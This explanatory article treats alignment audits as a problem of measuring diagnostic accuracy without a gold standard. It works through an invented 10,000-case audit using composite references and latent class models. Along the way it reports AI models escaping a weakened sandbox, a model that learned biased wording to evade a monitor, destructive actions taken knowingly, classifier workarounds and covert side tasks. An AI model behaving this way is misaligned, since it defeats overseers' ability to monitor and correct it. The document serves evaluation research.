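# Estimating the accuracy of interpretability, behavioural and red-team tests of AI models when no model's true alignment is known

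## Three kinds of audit evidence and no known truth

An alignment audit checks whether an AI model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. Auditors read the model's internal activations, score its behaviour in prepared scenarios, and have people or other models try to provoke it into misbehaving. All of these tests are sometimes wrong, and auditors need to know how often before they can judge how much to trust a result. The usual way to measure a test's error rate is to compare its results with the truth, but nobody knows the true alignment of the models that companies release.

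Medical researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades, because for many diseases no test can establish with certainty who is ill. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cited a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard, meaning an error-free method. Researchers without a gold standard have two main tools. A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule and treats the result as the truth. A latent class model treats the truth as an unobserved category and infers each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests. No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to alignment audits, so it is still unknown whether one could work there.

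### The terms of accuracy

A case is a unit that the auditor tests once with every test and assumes to have one true status. The target condition is the property the tests are meant to detect, here some stated form of misalignment. Prevalence (π) is the share of cases that have it. A test's sensitivity (Se) is the probability of a positive result when the target condition is present, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability of a negative result when the condition is absent. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − Sp.

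An auditor needs both numbers, and the prevalence too, because the positives are always a mixture of hits and false alarms. The share of all cases that test positive is

Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

A test with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 returns a positive on 24% of cases when prevalence is 20%, and two thirds of those positives are real. When prevalence is 1%, the same test returns a positive on 10.7% of cases, and only about 7% of those positives are real.

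The index test is the test whose accuracy someone is measuring, and the reference standard is whatever decides each case's status for that purpose. Sensitivity can be calculated by counting if the reference standard is error-free, but if it is faulty, some of its mistakes are attributed to the index test. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to treat one observer, such as a senior clinician, as infallible, and that doing so biases the estimated error rates of all the others.

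### How each test comes to a positive or a negative

The usual interpretability test is a probe, a classifier that labels an example as honest or deceptive based on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model's layers compute while it processes text. Researchers train the probe on examples whose labels they think they know. The probe then gives each new example a score, and the result is positive if the score passes a threshold fixed beforehand. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a probe's accuracy is defined only for a particular threshold.

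A behavioural test is a fixed set of scenarios with a rule for scoring what the model does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one that puts the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to be sealed off) and gives it tasks that mostly cannot be solved without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results over more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 reached for credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. The rate was much lower for three later models, at 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. It is fairly obvious whether a single scenario is positive or negative, but someone has to choose a cut-off to classify a whole model. A cut-off of 5% would pass Opus 5.5 and fail Sonnet 5.5,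 although their rates differ by less than two percentage points.

Red-teaming is an adaptive search, by people or by another model, for inputs that bring out misaligned behaviour. The result is positive if the search finds such behaviour and negative if the budget runs out first. Its sensitivity therefore depends on how long the search lasts and who conducts it. Its specificity can also fall, because under enough adversarial pressure a model without the target condition may still behave as if it had it. Red-teaming counts as one test in the statistical sense only if the budget, kind of attacker and scoring rule are the same for every case.

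### Why nobody knows the true status

The forms of misalignment that worry people most concern what a model believes and wants, which its outputs do not establish. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, examine this problem for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Evaluating a deception detector requires transcripts confidently labelled deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers do not have them.

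One difficulty is that misleading behaviour can be a conditioned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden misleads its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs is acting on what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice looks much more like the dog. Telling the two apart requires varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour follows the other party's beliefs, for example whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. In a harder case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and had a monitor penalise any mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect that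 this was a reflex, but they hold that only further investigation could tell. Until then, if a probe stays below its threshold on such a case, we cannot know whether the result is a correct negative or a missed positive.

Role-play also makes labels doubtful. MASK, a benchmark meant to measure honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that all was secure, and described its own posture and unwavering gaze as a novelist would. MASK's rule counts the answer as a lie, but it could as easily be fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in deployment, all but one rated most parts of MASK far less plausible than a control set of real users' prompts. Smith and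 colleagues acknowledge that the question is itself a nudge, since a model might not consider realism at all until asked.

To label a statement a lie, researchers commonly establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in the next, but its beliefs may change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different developer's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always restored its own identity. They think the Qwen prompt had changed what Gemini believed, which would mean that its false statement was honest.

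Wrong labels can distort estimates of a test's accuracy. In an invented example, a researcher has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but 40 are really role-play. A probe that flags 80% of the real deceptions and 10% of the role-play flags 48 + 4 = 52 transcripts, so the researcher reports a sensitivity of 0.52 when the true value is 0.80. A probe that had only learned to recognise role-play could also score well on a set like this.

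Smith and colleagues considered five ways round the missing labels, and thought each worth having but not enough:

- **Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** Falsehoods are easier to elicit, but one must still know what the model believes, and a falsehood told in character is as hard to classify as before.
- **Taking labels from the chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A written intention to deceive is rarely ambiguous. But this labels all unwritten deception as benign, so a detector of deception and a detector of talk about deception would score alike.
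- **Fine-tuning a known belief or behaviour into a model**, as in testbeds such as AuditBench, a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours. Whether the belief took hold is a question for the same methods that one would use on any other model, and training the model to hide the belief makes those methods less reliable.
- **Studying episodes from real use.** Actions are better evidence than talk, but the rival explanations multiply, and today's models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.
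- **Hoping that detectors trained on simple deception generalise.** The authors do not claim that this would fail. Their complaint is that nobody could at present check whether it had succeeded.

They thought chain-of-thought labels were sound for the models of 2025, but relying on those labels looks less safe now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

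The argument does not cover every target condition. If the auditor only wants to know whether a model opened files outside its sandbox, they can check each test result against the computer's logs and count how many are correct. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an observable target like this would be useful, though it would be a different target. It would not cover a model that behaves well until misbehaving is to its advantage, which is the kind of model auditors want interpretability tests to detect.

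### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a long document of test results and risk judgements. Anthropic's recent cards contain both behavioural and interpretability evidence on the same model, sometimes about the same conduct. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals in a scored scenario. It also reported that interpretability analyses of the model's activations indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them.

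The main alignment test in the Mythos 5.1 card is an automated behavioural audit, and the card includes a subsection on the audit's potential blind spots. Analyses of the model's internals come later, in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is, so interpretability serves mainly as a check on the behavioural result. Opus 5.5 followed in September and had the best scores of any model on the audit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios but still has limits. Outside testing does not necessarily add another alignment test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Opus 5.5 before release but concentrated on its effect on AI research and development and did not try to assess its alignment.

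The executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card gives no sensitivity or specificity for the audit, the monitoring or the analyses of internals. It does give rates of positives. Monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and found no long-horizon strategic deception. Without a known sensitivity, it is unclear how reassuring that zero is. If the monitoring caught one such episode in twenty, it would miss all of ten episodes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

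Anthropic states its overall judgements in words, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes themselves, and the alignment assessment. Taken alone, each line supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they do not share the same errors, which readers cannot check from the wording alone. The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, updates the case by listing what has changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic thinks the model's greater capabilities weaken the claim based on the alignment assessment, but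 still considers its conclusions overdetermined.

The rate of positives in the sandbox test fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the test is meant to detect a disposition to break out in real use, the rate could have fallen because the disposition became less common or because the test became less sensitive to it. We can't tell which without knowing the models' true dispositions. The test may well be less sensitive when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

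### What counts as a case

Before calculating anything, the auditor has to decide what counts as one case. It could be a whole model, which fits the question people usually ask. But a developer releases only a handful of models a year, and even these are not always distinct. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a study of underlying alignment that included both would count one case twice.

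Checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training, are more plentiful. But neighbouring checkpoints are near copies, so a probe that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next, whereas the standard methods assume that errors on different cases are independent.

If the unit tested is an episode, a single stretch of a model's behaviour, an auditor has thousands of cases to use. But the target condition changes from "this model is disposed to deceive" to "the model is deceiving here", and the auditor would need a further argument to link the two. Episodes are also awkward to red-team, because the red team would have to start from the saved transcript and try a fixed number of continuations. If prompts can alter what a model believes, some continuations will turn the episode into a different case.

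Every test has to run on every case. Walter and Irwig list this first among the assumptions behind the methods they review. In their example, three readers each examined the chest X-rays of the same 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining, which gives eight possible patterns of positive and negative readings. All three readers found thickening in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. The other 145 men were spread over the six mixed patterns.

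Auditors do not generally work this way. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists interpretability investigations as a follow-up to deception by omission that alignment evaluations had already found. This is a sensible way to study a suspicious episode, but it gives an incomplete measurement of the interpretability test because nobody learns what the test would have found in the episodes that looked clean.

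### An invented audit of 10,000 cases

The running example is a made-up audit of 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 have the target condition, a prevalence of 20%. The probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the behavioural test 0.60 and 0.95, and red-teaming 0.70 and 0.90. The tests' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among cases with the same true status, one test's result doesn't help predict another's.

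These figures determine the expected number of cases with each pattern of test results. A case with the condition is positive on all three tests with probability 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.336, which gives 672 of the 2,000 cases. A case without it is positive on all three with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, which gives 4 of the 8,000. The expected total for this pattern is therefore 676. In the table, 1 means a positive result and 0 means a negative one.

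| Probe | Behavioural test | Red team | Cases | With the condition (hidden) | Without it (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 676 | 672 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 324 | 288 | 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 524 | 448 | 76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 876 | 192 | 684 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 204 | 168 | 36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 396 | 72 | 324 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 796 | 112 | 684 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,204 | 48 | 6,156 |

The auditor sees only the "Cases" column. Of the 6,204 cases that pass every test, 48 have the target condition, but the auditor has no data that shows which ones.

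Suppose the auditor treats the behavioural test's results as the truth. The test is positive on 1,600 cases, and the probe is positive on 1,000 of those, so the probe's sensitivity appears to be 0.625. The behavioural test is negative on the other 8,400 cases, and the probe is negative on 7,000 of those, for an apparent specificity of 0.83. Both figures are too low, the first by a wide margin, because the calculation counts the behavioural test's mistakes as the probe's.

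If the auditor had run the probe and the red team only on the 1,600 behavioural positives, four of the eight rows would merge into a single row of 8,400 cases, 800 of which have the condition.

In the full table, the probe is positive on 24% of cases, the behavioural test on 16% and the red team on 22%. If the three tests were independent, all of them would be positive together on about 84 cases in 10,000. They are positive together on 676, and in this example the excess can only come from the hidden status that each test imperfectly detects.

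## Composite reference standards

The probe in the invented audit looked worse than it was because the auditor treated the behavioural test's results as the truth. An auditor who also has red-team results can combine the two tests into a composite reference standard, using a rule that assigns a status to every possible combination of results. The combined tests are called component tests.

Under the "either" rule, a case counts as having the condition if at least one component test is positive. Under the "both" rule, every component test must be positive. A majority rule requires more than half of the tests to be positive, so it differs from "both" only when there are three or more tests.

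### The error rates of a composite

A composite has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own. If the component tests err independently of one another, we can find both by multiplication. Under "either", the composite misses a case with the condition only when both tests miss it. The behavioural test misses 40% of such cases and the red team misses 30%, so the composite misses 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% and its sensitivity is 0.88. However, a case without the condition must now pass two tests instead of one, and it does so with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. With B for the behavioural test and R for the red team:

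Se(either) = 1 − (1 − Se_B)(1 − Se_R)

Sp(either) = Sp_B × Sp_R

The "both" rule reverses the pattern. The two tests are positive together on 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of cases with the condition, and on only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases without it:

Se(both) = Se_B × Se_R

Sp(both) = 1 − (1 − Sp_B)(1 − Sp_R)

The "both" composite therefore has a sensitivity of 0.42 and a specificity of 0.995. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives these formulas and those for the bias each rule produces in the index test's figures.

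### The case for composites

*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test When a Gold Standard Does Not Exist* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) formalised researchers' existing practice of combining reference tests. Alonzo and Pepe wanted to replace discrepant resolution, a popular procedure in which a laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect reference and runs a further test only on the specimens where the two disagree.

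Alonzo and Pepe's example uses 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay for chlamydia, and the usual reference was cell culture, which rarely gives false positives but misses some infections. Culture was positive on 23 specimens and the immunoassay on 20 of those, for an apparent sensitivity of 0.87. The two tests disagreed on ten specimens. Settling these by PCR, which detects the organism's DNA, raised the sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 0.92. This method, called discrepant resolution, ignores the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests. Alonzo and Pepe instead counted a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, which meant using PCR on those 294 as well. PCR was positive on two of them, so the immunoassay had found 24 infections out of 29, or 0.83. If PCR had been positive on nine of them, the sensitivity would have been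 0.67.

Alonzo and Pepe recommend the composite mainly because its rule is explicit. Readers can see what "infected" means in the study, and the new test's result doesn't affect that definition. This is part of their reason for preferring it to latent class models, which never define infection explicitly and whose estimates reach clinicians from what Alonzo and Pepe call a "black-box" algorithm.

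An auditor can also save money by not running every test in the composite on every case. Suppose red-teaming is the most expensive test in the audit. Under the "either" rule, the auditor need not red-team the 1,600 cases that are positive on the behavioural test, because their status is already settled. Of the other 8,400, the probe is positive on 1,400, and the auditor would red-team all of those. The remaining 7,000 are negative on both tests, and the auditor could red-team a random tenth of them. If the red team finds something in 80 of those 700, the auditor counts them as 800. This takes 2,100 red-team runs instead of 10,000, but it makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise. In the chlamydia data, running PCR on only half of the double negatives would have raised the standard error of that estimate by 15%.

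Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, defend the method on similar grounds. They argue that a fixed rule is transparent and reproducible, and that it resembles how doctors already diagnose conditions such as rheumatic fever. They concede that choosing the rule is subjective, and that a composite can reduce the bias from an imperfect reference but is unlikely to remove it.

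The choice of rule can change the accuracy estimates a great deal. They give an example of 100 patients, based loosely on a study of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, with culture and microscopy as the component tests. If a positive result on either component is enough for a diagnosis, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.98. If both must be positive, the same data give 0.96 and 0.80. They advise researchers to fix the rule before the study and to report the index test's results separately for every combination of component results. An auditor who followed this advice would publish something like the "Cases" column of the eight-row table, and readers could then apply any rule they liked.

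### Keeping the index test out of the reference

An auditor could easily use discrepant resolution without knowing the name. Suppose they compare the probe with the behavioural test and send only the 2,000 cases where the two disagree to the red team. Where the two agree, their shared result stands. This is equivalent to taking the majority result of all three tests, so the probe's own result helps set the standard it is judged against. The majority is positive on 1,728 cases and the probe is positive on 1,524 of those, which gives the probe an apparent sensitivity of 0.88, although its true sensitivity is 0.80. Its apparent specificity is 0.89, which is about right.

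If we replace the probe with a coin toss, the coin has an apparent sensitivity of 0.77, although it detects nothing. The behavioural test and the red team are both positive on 880 cases, and the coin is positive on half of these. They disagree on 2,040 cases, where the coin determines the majority result, so the majority is positive on the 1,020 of these where the coin is positive. The majority is therefore positive on 880 + 1,020 = 1,900 cases in total, and the coin's apparent sensitivity is (440 + 1,020) / 1,900, or 0.77.

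Other rules can be worse. If the probe is one of three tests in an "either" composite, which is positive when any test is positive, every case that the composite classes as negative is also negative on the probe. The probe's apparent specificity is therefore 1, however low its true specificity. If the rule instead requires all three tests to be positive, every case classed as positive is also positive on the probe, so the probe's apparent sensitivity is 1.

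A simulation in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) shows the effect for a protein that doctors use to diagnose Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The criteria for diagnosing living patients already include the protein, so judging it against them overestimated its sensitivity, and overestimated its specificity by up to 20%. Autopsy avoids this circularity, but few patients have one, which made the protein's specificity look up to 24% too low in the simulation.

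Subtil and colleagues found that discrepant resolution came closest to the truth in much of the range they examined, provided the tests' errors were independent. But it tends to overestimate accuracy, which they consider a more serious mistake in medicine than underestimating it. Overestimating also seems worse for a probe that a developer relies on to catch deception.

The probe can also influence the reference standard without being one of its components. If red-teamers can see its scores, they may search harder where the scores are high, and the cases they find will then agree with the probe more than they should. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend that the people who run each component test be blinded to the results of the others if those results could sway their judgement. A red team should also be blinded to the probe's scores.

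### The probe against three references

The auditor can leave the probe out of the composite and judge it against "behavioural test or red team" or against "behavioural test and red team". The "or" composite is positive on 2,920 cases, and the probe is positive on 1,524 of them, so the probe's apparent sensitivity is 0.52. It was 0.63 against the behavioural test alone. The composite's estimate is further from the true value of 0.80, although the composite catches 88% of the real cases and the behavioural test only 60%.

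To see why, let f be the share of the reference's positives that do not have the condition, and let m be the share of its negatives that do. If the probe and the reference err independently, the results of Subtil and colleagues amount to this, where Se and Sp are the probe's true values:

Apparent Se = Se − f × (Se + Sp − 1)

Apparent Sp = Sp − m × (Se + Sp − 1)

The probe is positive on 80% of real cases but only 10% of the others, so false positives in the reference lower the probe's apparent sensitivity from 0.80 towards 0.10. When the reference misses a real case, the apparent specificity falls, because the reference counts that case as a negative and the probe is usually positive on it. If the reference also has false positives, missed cases lower the apparent sensitivity too, because the false positives then make up a larger share of the reference's positives.

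| Reference | Prevalence | Share of its positives that are real | Probe's apparent Se | Probe's apparent Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test alone | 20% | 75% | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Behavioural test or red team | 20% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Behavioural test and red team | 20% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Behavioural test alone | 5% | 39% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Behavioural test or red team | 5% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
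| Behavioural test and red team | 5% | 82% | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Adding the red team under the "either" rule produces 1,320 new positives, of which only 560 (42%) are real, compared with 75% of the positives the reference already had. A second red team with the same accuracy and independent errors would further lower the share of positives that are real. The composite's sensitivity would rise to 0.96, its specificity would fall to 0.77, and the probe's apparent sensitivity would drop to 0.46. The probe's apparent specificity would improve slightly, to 0.89, because few real cases would be left among the negatives. Whether the extra test makes the reference better or worse therefore depends on which of the probe's two error rates the auditor cares about.

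Dendukuri and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, warn about this effect. One of their examples is a composite from a South African study of children with symptoms of tuberculosis, which counts a child as having the disease if any one of culture, smear microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive. The composite finds cases that culture misses, but each added test also adds false positives. They attribute the problem to classifying each patient as yes or no and then ignoring the uncertainty in that classification. A child who is positive on all four tests counts the same as a child who is positive only on the skin test. They propose using a latent class model instead, which gives each patient a probability of having the disease.

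### The same composite at a different prevalence

When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the "either" composite still catches 88% of real cases, but the number it catches falls from 1,760 to 440. Its false positives rise from 1,160 to about 1,378 because more of the sample lacks the condition. Only 24% of its positives are now real, and the probe's apparent sensitivity is 0.27.

If a developer's training reduced misalignment from 20% of cases to 5%, the probe's apparent sensitivity would fall by about half, even though the probe itself had not changed. The developer might well conclude that newer models had learned to evade it.

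Researchers disagree about how far a shared composite would help. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, found 21 studies that had used a composite, no two of them the same. They recommend a single standard composite so that results can be compared across studies. Dendukuri and colleagues argue, in effect, that this cannot work where prevalence varies. The arithmetic above supports this, at least for composites that produce false positives. If two AI developers used the same tests and the same "either" rule, but one had a prevalence of 20% and the other 5%, they would report sensitivities of 0.52 and 0.27 for the same probe. A standard rule would still help by removing one source of disagreement, but the developers would also need to know their prevalences, which are among the things they are trying to find out.

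### When "either" is safe

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) state in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* that an "either" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component test has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's.

If every test in a composite has perfect specificity, the composite has no false positives, so f is zero and the apparent sensitivity is correct at any prevalence. Adding another such test can only help, because it finds more of the real cases without adding false positives. If the behavioural test and the red team both had perfect specificity in the running example, the probe's apparent sensitivity would be 0.80 against either test or the composite. Its apparent specificity would be 0.84 against the behavioural test alone and 0.88 against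 the composite.

The typhoid paper uses an invented example to show what happens when these conditions hold and when they fail. Its new test happens to have the same accuracy as the probe, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and prevalence is again 20%. One reference is blood culture, which is assumed to have perfect specificity but only 50% sensitivity. If the new test and blood culture err independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, its true value, and its apparent specificity is 82.2%. Storey and colleagues then build a composite that requires fever and a positive result on either blood culture or a second test that is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. The composite's sensitivity is higher than blood culture's, at 74%, but its specificity is only 88%, and the new test's apparent sensitivity against it falls to 52.5%.

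They also consider a new test that tends to miss the same patients as blood culture. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients who have typhoid, the new test's apparent sensitivity against blood culture rises to 96%. Blood culture again has no false positives in this example, so a reference test's perfect specificity does not prevent shared errors from inflating the new test's apparent sensitivity.

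When the new test shares errors with the second test instead, at a correlation of 0.7, its figures against the composite are 75.4% and 92.6%. Storey and colleagues note that no other comparison in the example comes as close to the truth on both measures. The figures are this close only because the composite's false positives lower the estimate while the shared errors raise it. Someone evaluating a real test could not know that the two effects had nearly cancelled.

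### Whether a reproduced red-team finding is enough

Blood culture is highly specific because the laboratory grows the organism itself. The nearest equivalent in an alignment audit may be a red-team finding that someone else can reproduce by running the same input and getting the same misbehaviour.

How close this comes to perfect specificity depends on the target condition. If the condition is that some input of a stated kind will make the model open files outside its sandbox, a logged and reproduced instance proves it, and the specificity is 1 apart from errors in the logs. But if the condition is a disposition to deceive strategically, reproducing the behaviour shows only that it was not a fluke. A model that was playing a role, or that has the sort of conditioned reflex Smith and colleagues describe, will probably repeat the behaviour too.

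Suppose 600 of the red team's 800 false positives in the running example were flukes that never recur, and the other 200 were role-play that recurs every time. Requiring reproduction would then raise the red team's specificity from 0.90 to 0.975. If its sensitivity stayed at 0.70, the probe's apparent sensitivity against it would be a tolerable 0.71 at 20% prevalence, but only 0.25 at 1%. Keeping the error in this estimate below 0.05 at 1% prevalence would require a red-team specificity of about 0.9995. Requiring reproduction could also lower the red team's sensitivity, because a model that misbehaves only occasionally may not do so again when the auditor checks.

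Even if the red team had perfect specificity, the auditor would not know which of its negatives were real cases. Suppose the red team has no false positives and finds 70% of real cases. It is positive on 1,400 cases, and the probe is positive on 1,120 of those. This gives the correct sensitivity for the probe, 0.80, provided that the red team doesn't mainly find the blatant cases that a probe also finds easily.

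The red team finds nothing in the other 8,600 cases, but the probe is positive on 1,280 of them. Each of these is either a real case that the red team missed or a false alarm from the probe, and the counts do not determine how many there are of each. If the red team missed nothing, all 1,280 are false alarms, so the probe's specificity is 0.85 and the prevalence is 14%. If all 1,280 are real, the red team must have missed 1,600 cases, because the probe catches only 80% of real cases. That is more than half of all real cases, and it makes the probe's specificity 1 and the prevalence 30%. Every possibility between these extremes fits the same counts, including the true specificity of 0.90 and prevalence of 20%.

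## How agreement among three tests can yield their accuracy

A latent class model leaves each case's status unknown, whereas a composite requires the auditor to give every case a verdict. The auditor then looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each pattern of results occurred. If the three tests err independently, the eight counts in the invented audit are enough to recover the sensitivity and specificity of all three.

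### Two classes and a likelihood

The statistical model goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with errors in patient records. Walter and Irwig describe one of its examples, in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery and nobody had correct ratings to compare theirs with. Researchers now apply the same statistical model to language models that grade other models' answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to such judges' yes-or-no verdicts without using any correct grades.

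There are two hidden classes, cases with the target condition and cases without it. Within each class, the probability of a whole pattern is a product, as it was in the table for the invented audit. With P for the probe, B for the behavioural test and R for the red team, the probability that the probe and the red team are positive and the behavioural test negative is

π × Se_P × (1 − Se_B) × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_P) × Sp_B × (1 − Sp_R).

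The invented audit's values give 0.0448 + 0.0076 = 0.0524, or 524 cases in 10,000.

The likelihood is the probability of getting all the observed results, given some choice of π and the error rates. Let a_j be the probability that a case with the condition shows pattern j, b_j the probability that a case without it does, and n_j the number of cases with that pattern. The logarithm of the likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

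log L = Σ n_j × log(π × a_j + (1 − π) × b_j),

where the sum runs over the eight patterns. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values that make this as large as possible.

The requirement that every test run on every case can be relaxed somewhat. According to the user's guide to Stan, a programming language for statistical models, it is relatively straightforward to extend the model to raters who skip some items. But the skipped cases have to be random, or nearly so, which rules out running interpretability tools only on suspicious episodes.

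### Solving for the error rates

Pepe had complained that latent class estimates come out of a black box. She later addressed this problem for three tests in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005), which derives formulas simple enough to work through with a calculator. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved equivalent results for machine-learning classifiers, and their method also works for more than three classifiers.

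The derivation is simplest in terms of d = Se + Sp − 1, which is a test's rate of positives among cases with the condition minus its rate among the others. The probe's d is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, while a coin toss has a d of zero.

Let p be the share of all cases on which a test is positive. The test's positive rate is higher than p by (1 − π)d among cases with the condition and lower than p by πd among the others. The probe is positive on 24% of all cases, 80% of those with the condition and 10% of the others, so these gaps are 0.56 and 0.14.

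The covariance of two tests is the share of cases on which both are positive, minus the share we would expect if the tests were unrelated. It is also the average product of the two tests' deviations from their own p. Since the tests are independent within each class, we can multiply the gaps there and then average over the classes:

π × (1 − π)d_P × (1 − π)d_B + (1 − π) × πd_P × πd_B = π(1 − π) × d_P × d_B

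The third central moment does the same for three tests at once. The product of three negative gaps is negative, so the second class now subtracts from the total:

π(1 − π)³ × d_P d_B d_R − (1 − π)π³ × d_P d_B d_R = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × d_P d_B d_R

The auditor can calculate the left-hand quantities, the covariances and the third moment, from the observed counts alone.

| Quantity | Calculation from the counts | Value |
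|---|---|---|
| Covariance of probe and behavioural test | 0.1000 − 0.24 × 0.16 | 0.0616 |
| Covariance of probe and red team | 0.1200 − 0.24 × 0.22 | 0.0672 |
| Covariance of behavioural test and red team | 0.0880 − 0.16 × 0.22 | 0.0528 |
| Third central moment | 0.0676 − 0.1000 × 0.22 − 0.1200 × 0.16 − 0.0880 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.24 × 0.16 × 0.22 | 0.022176 |

Dividing the third moment by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives a number that Pepe and Janes call V. If all three tests are better than chance, the d's cancel, and only prevalence is left:

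V = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

Here V = 0.022176 / 0.014784 = 1.5. Squaring both sides gives π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²), and solving that for π gives

π = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²)).

(The working paper by Pepe and Janes has a plus sign inside the root, which must be a misprint, since it would put π below 0 or above 1.) With V = 1.5, the root is 0.30, so the prevalence π is either 0.20 or 0.80. We take 0.20 for now.

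To find the probe's d, multiply its two covariances and divide by the covariance that doesn't involve it. The result is 0.0616 × 0.0672 / 0.0528 = 0.0784, which equals π(1 − π) × d_P². Its square root is 0.28, and dividing by √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40 gives d_P = 0.70. Then:

Se_P = p + (1 − π)d_P = 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.80

1 − Sp_P = p − πd_P = 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10

The same steps give 0.60 and 0.95 for the behavioural test, and 0.70 and 0.90 for the red team. These are the true values, and the calculation never used the hidden columns.

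Pepe and Janes explain the division as a form of calibration. If the behavioural test and the red team are only weakly related to each other but both are strongly related to the probe, then the probe must be the accurate one. This inference holds only if the hidden status is the only reason the tests agree.

They had no such explanation for prevalence, and found it intriguing that it depends only on V and not on how often each test is positive. But V is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the hidden status, coded as 1 for cases with the condition and 0 for the rest. V is positive when the condition is rare, because the tests' agreement then appears as occasional clusters of positives among negatives. It is negative when the condition is very common and the clusters are of negatives, and zero at a prevalence of one half.

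The method fails if one of the tests is no better than a coin toss, because its covariance with each of the other two is then zero and V becomes zero divided by zero. The auditor would notice this, since the covariances can be calculated from the data.

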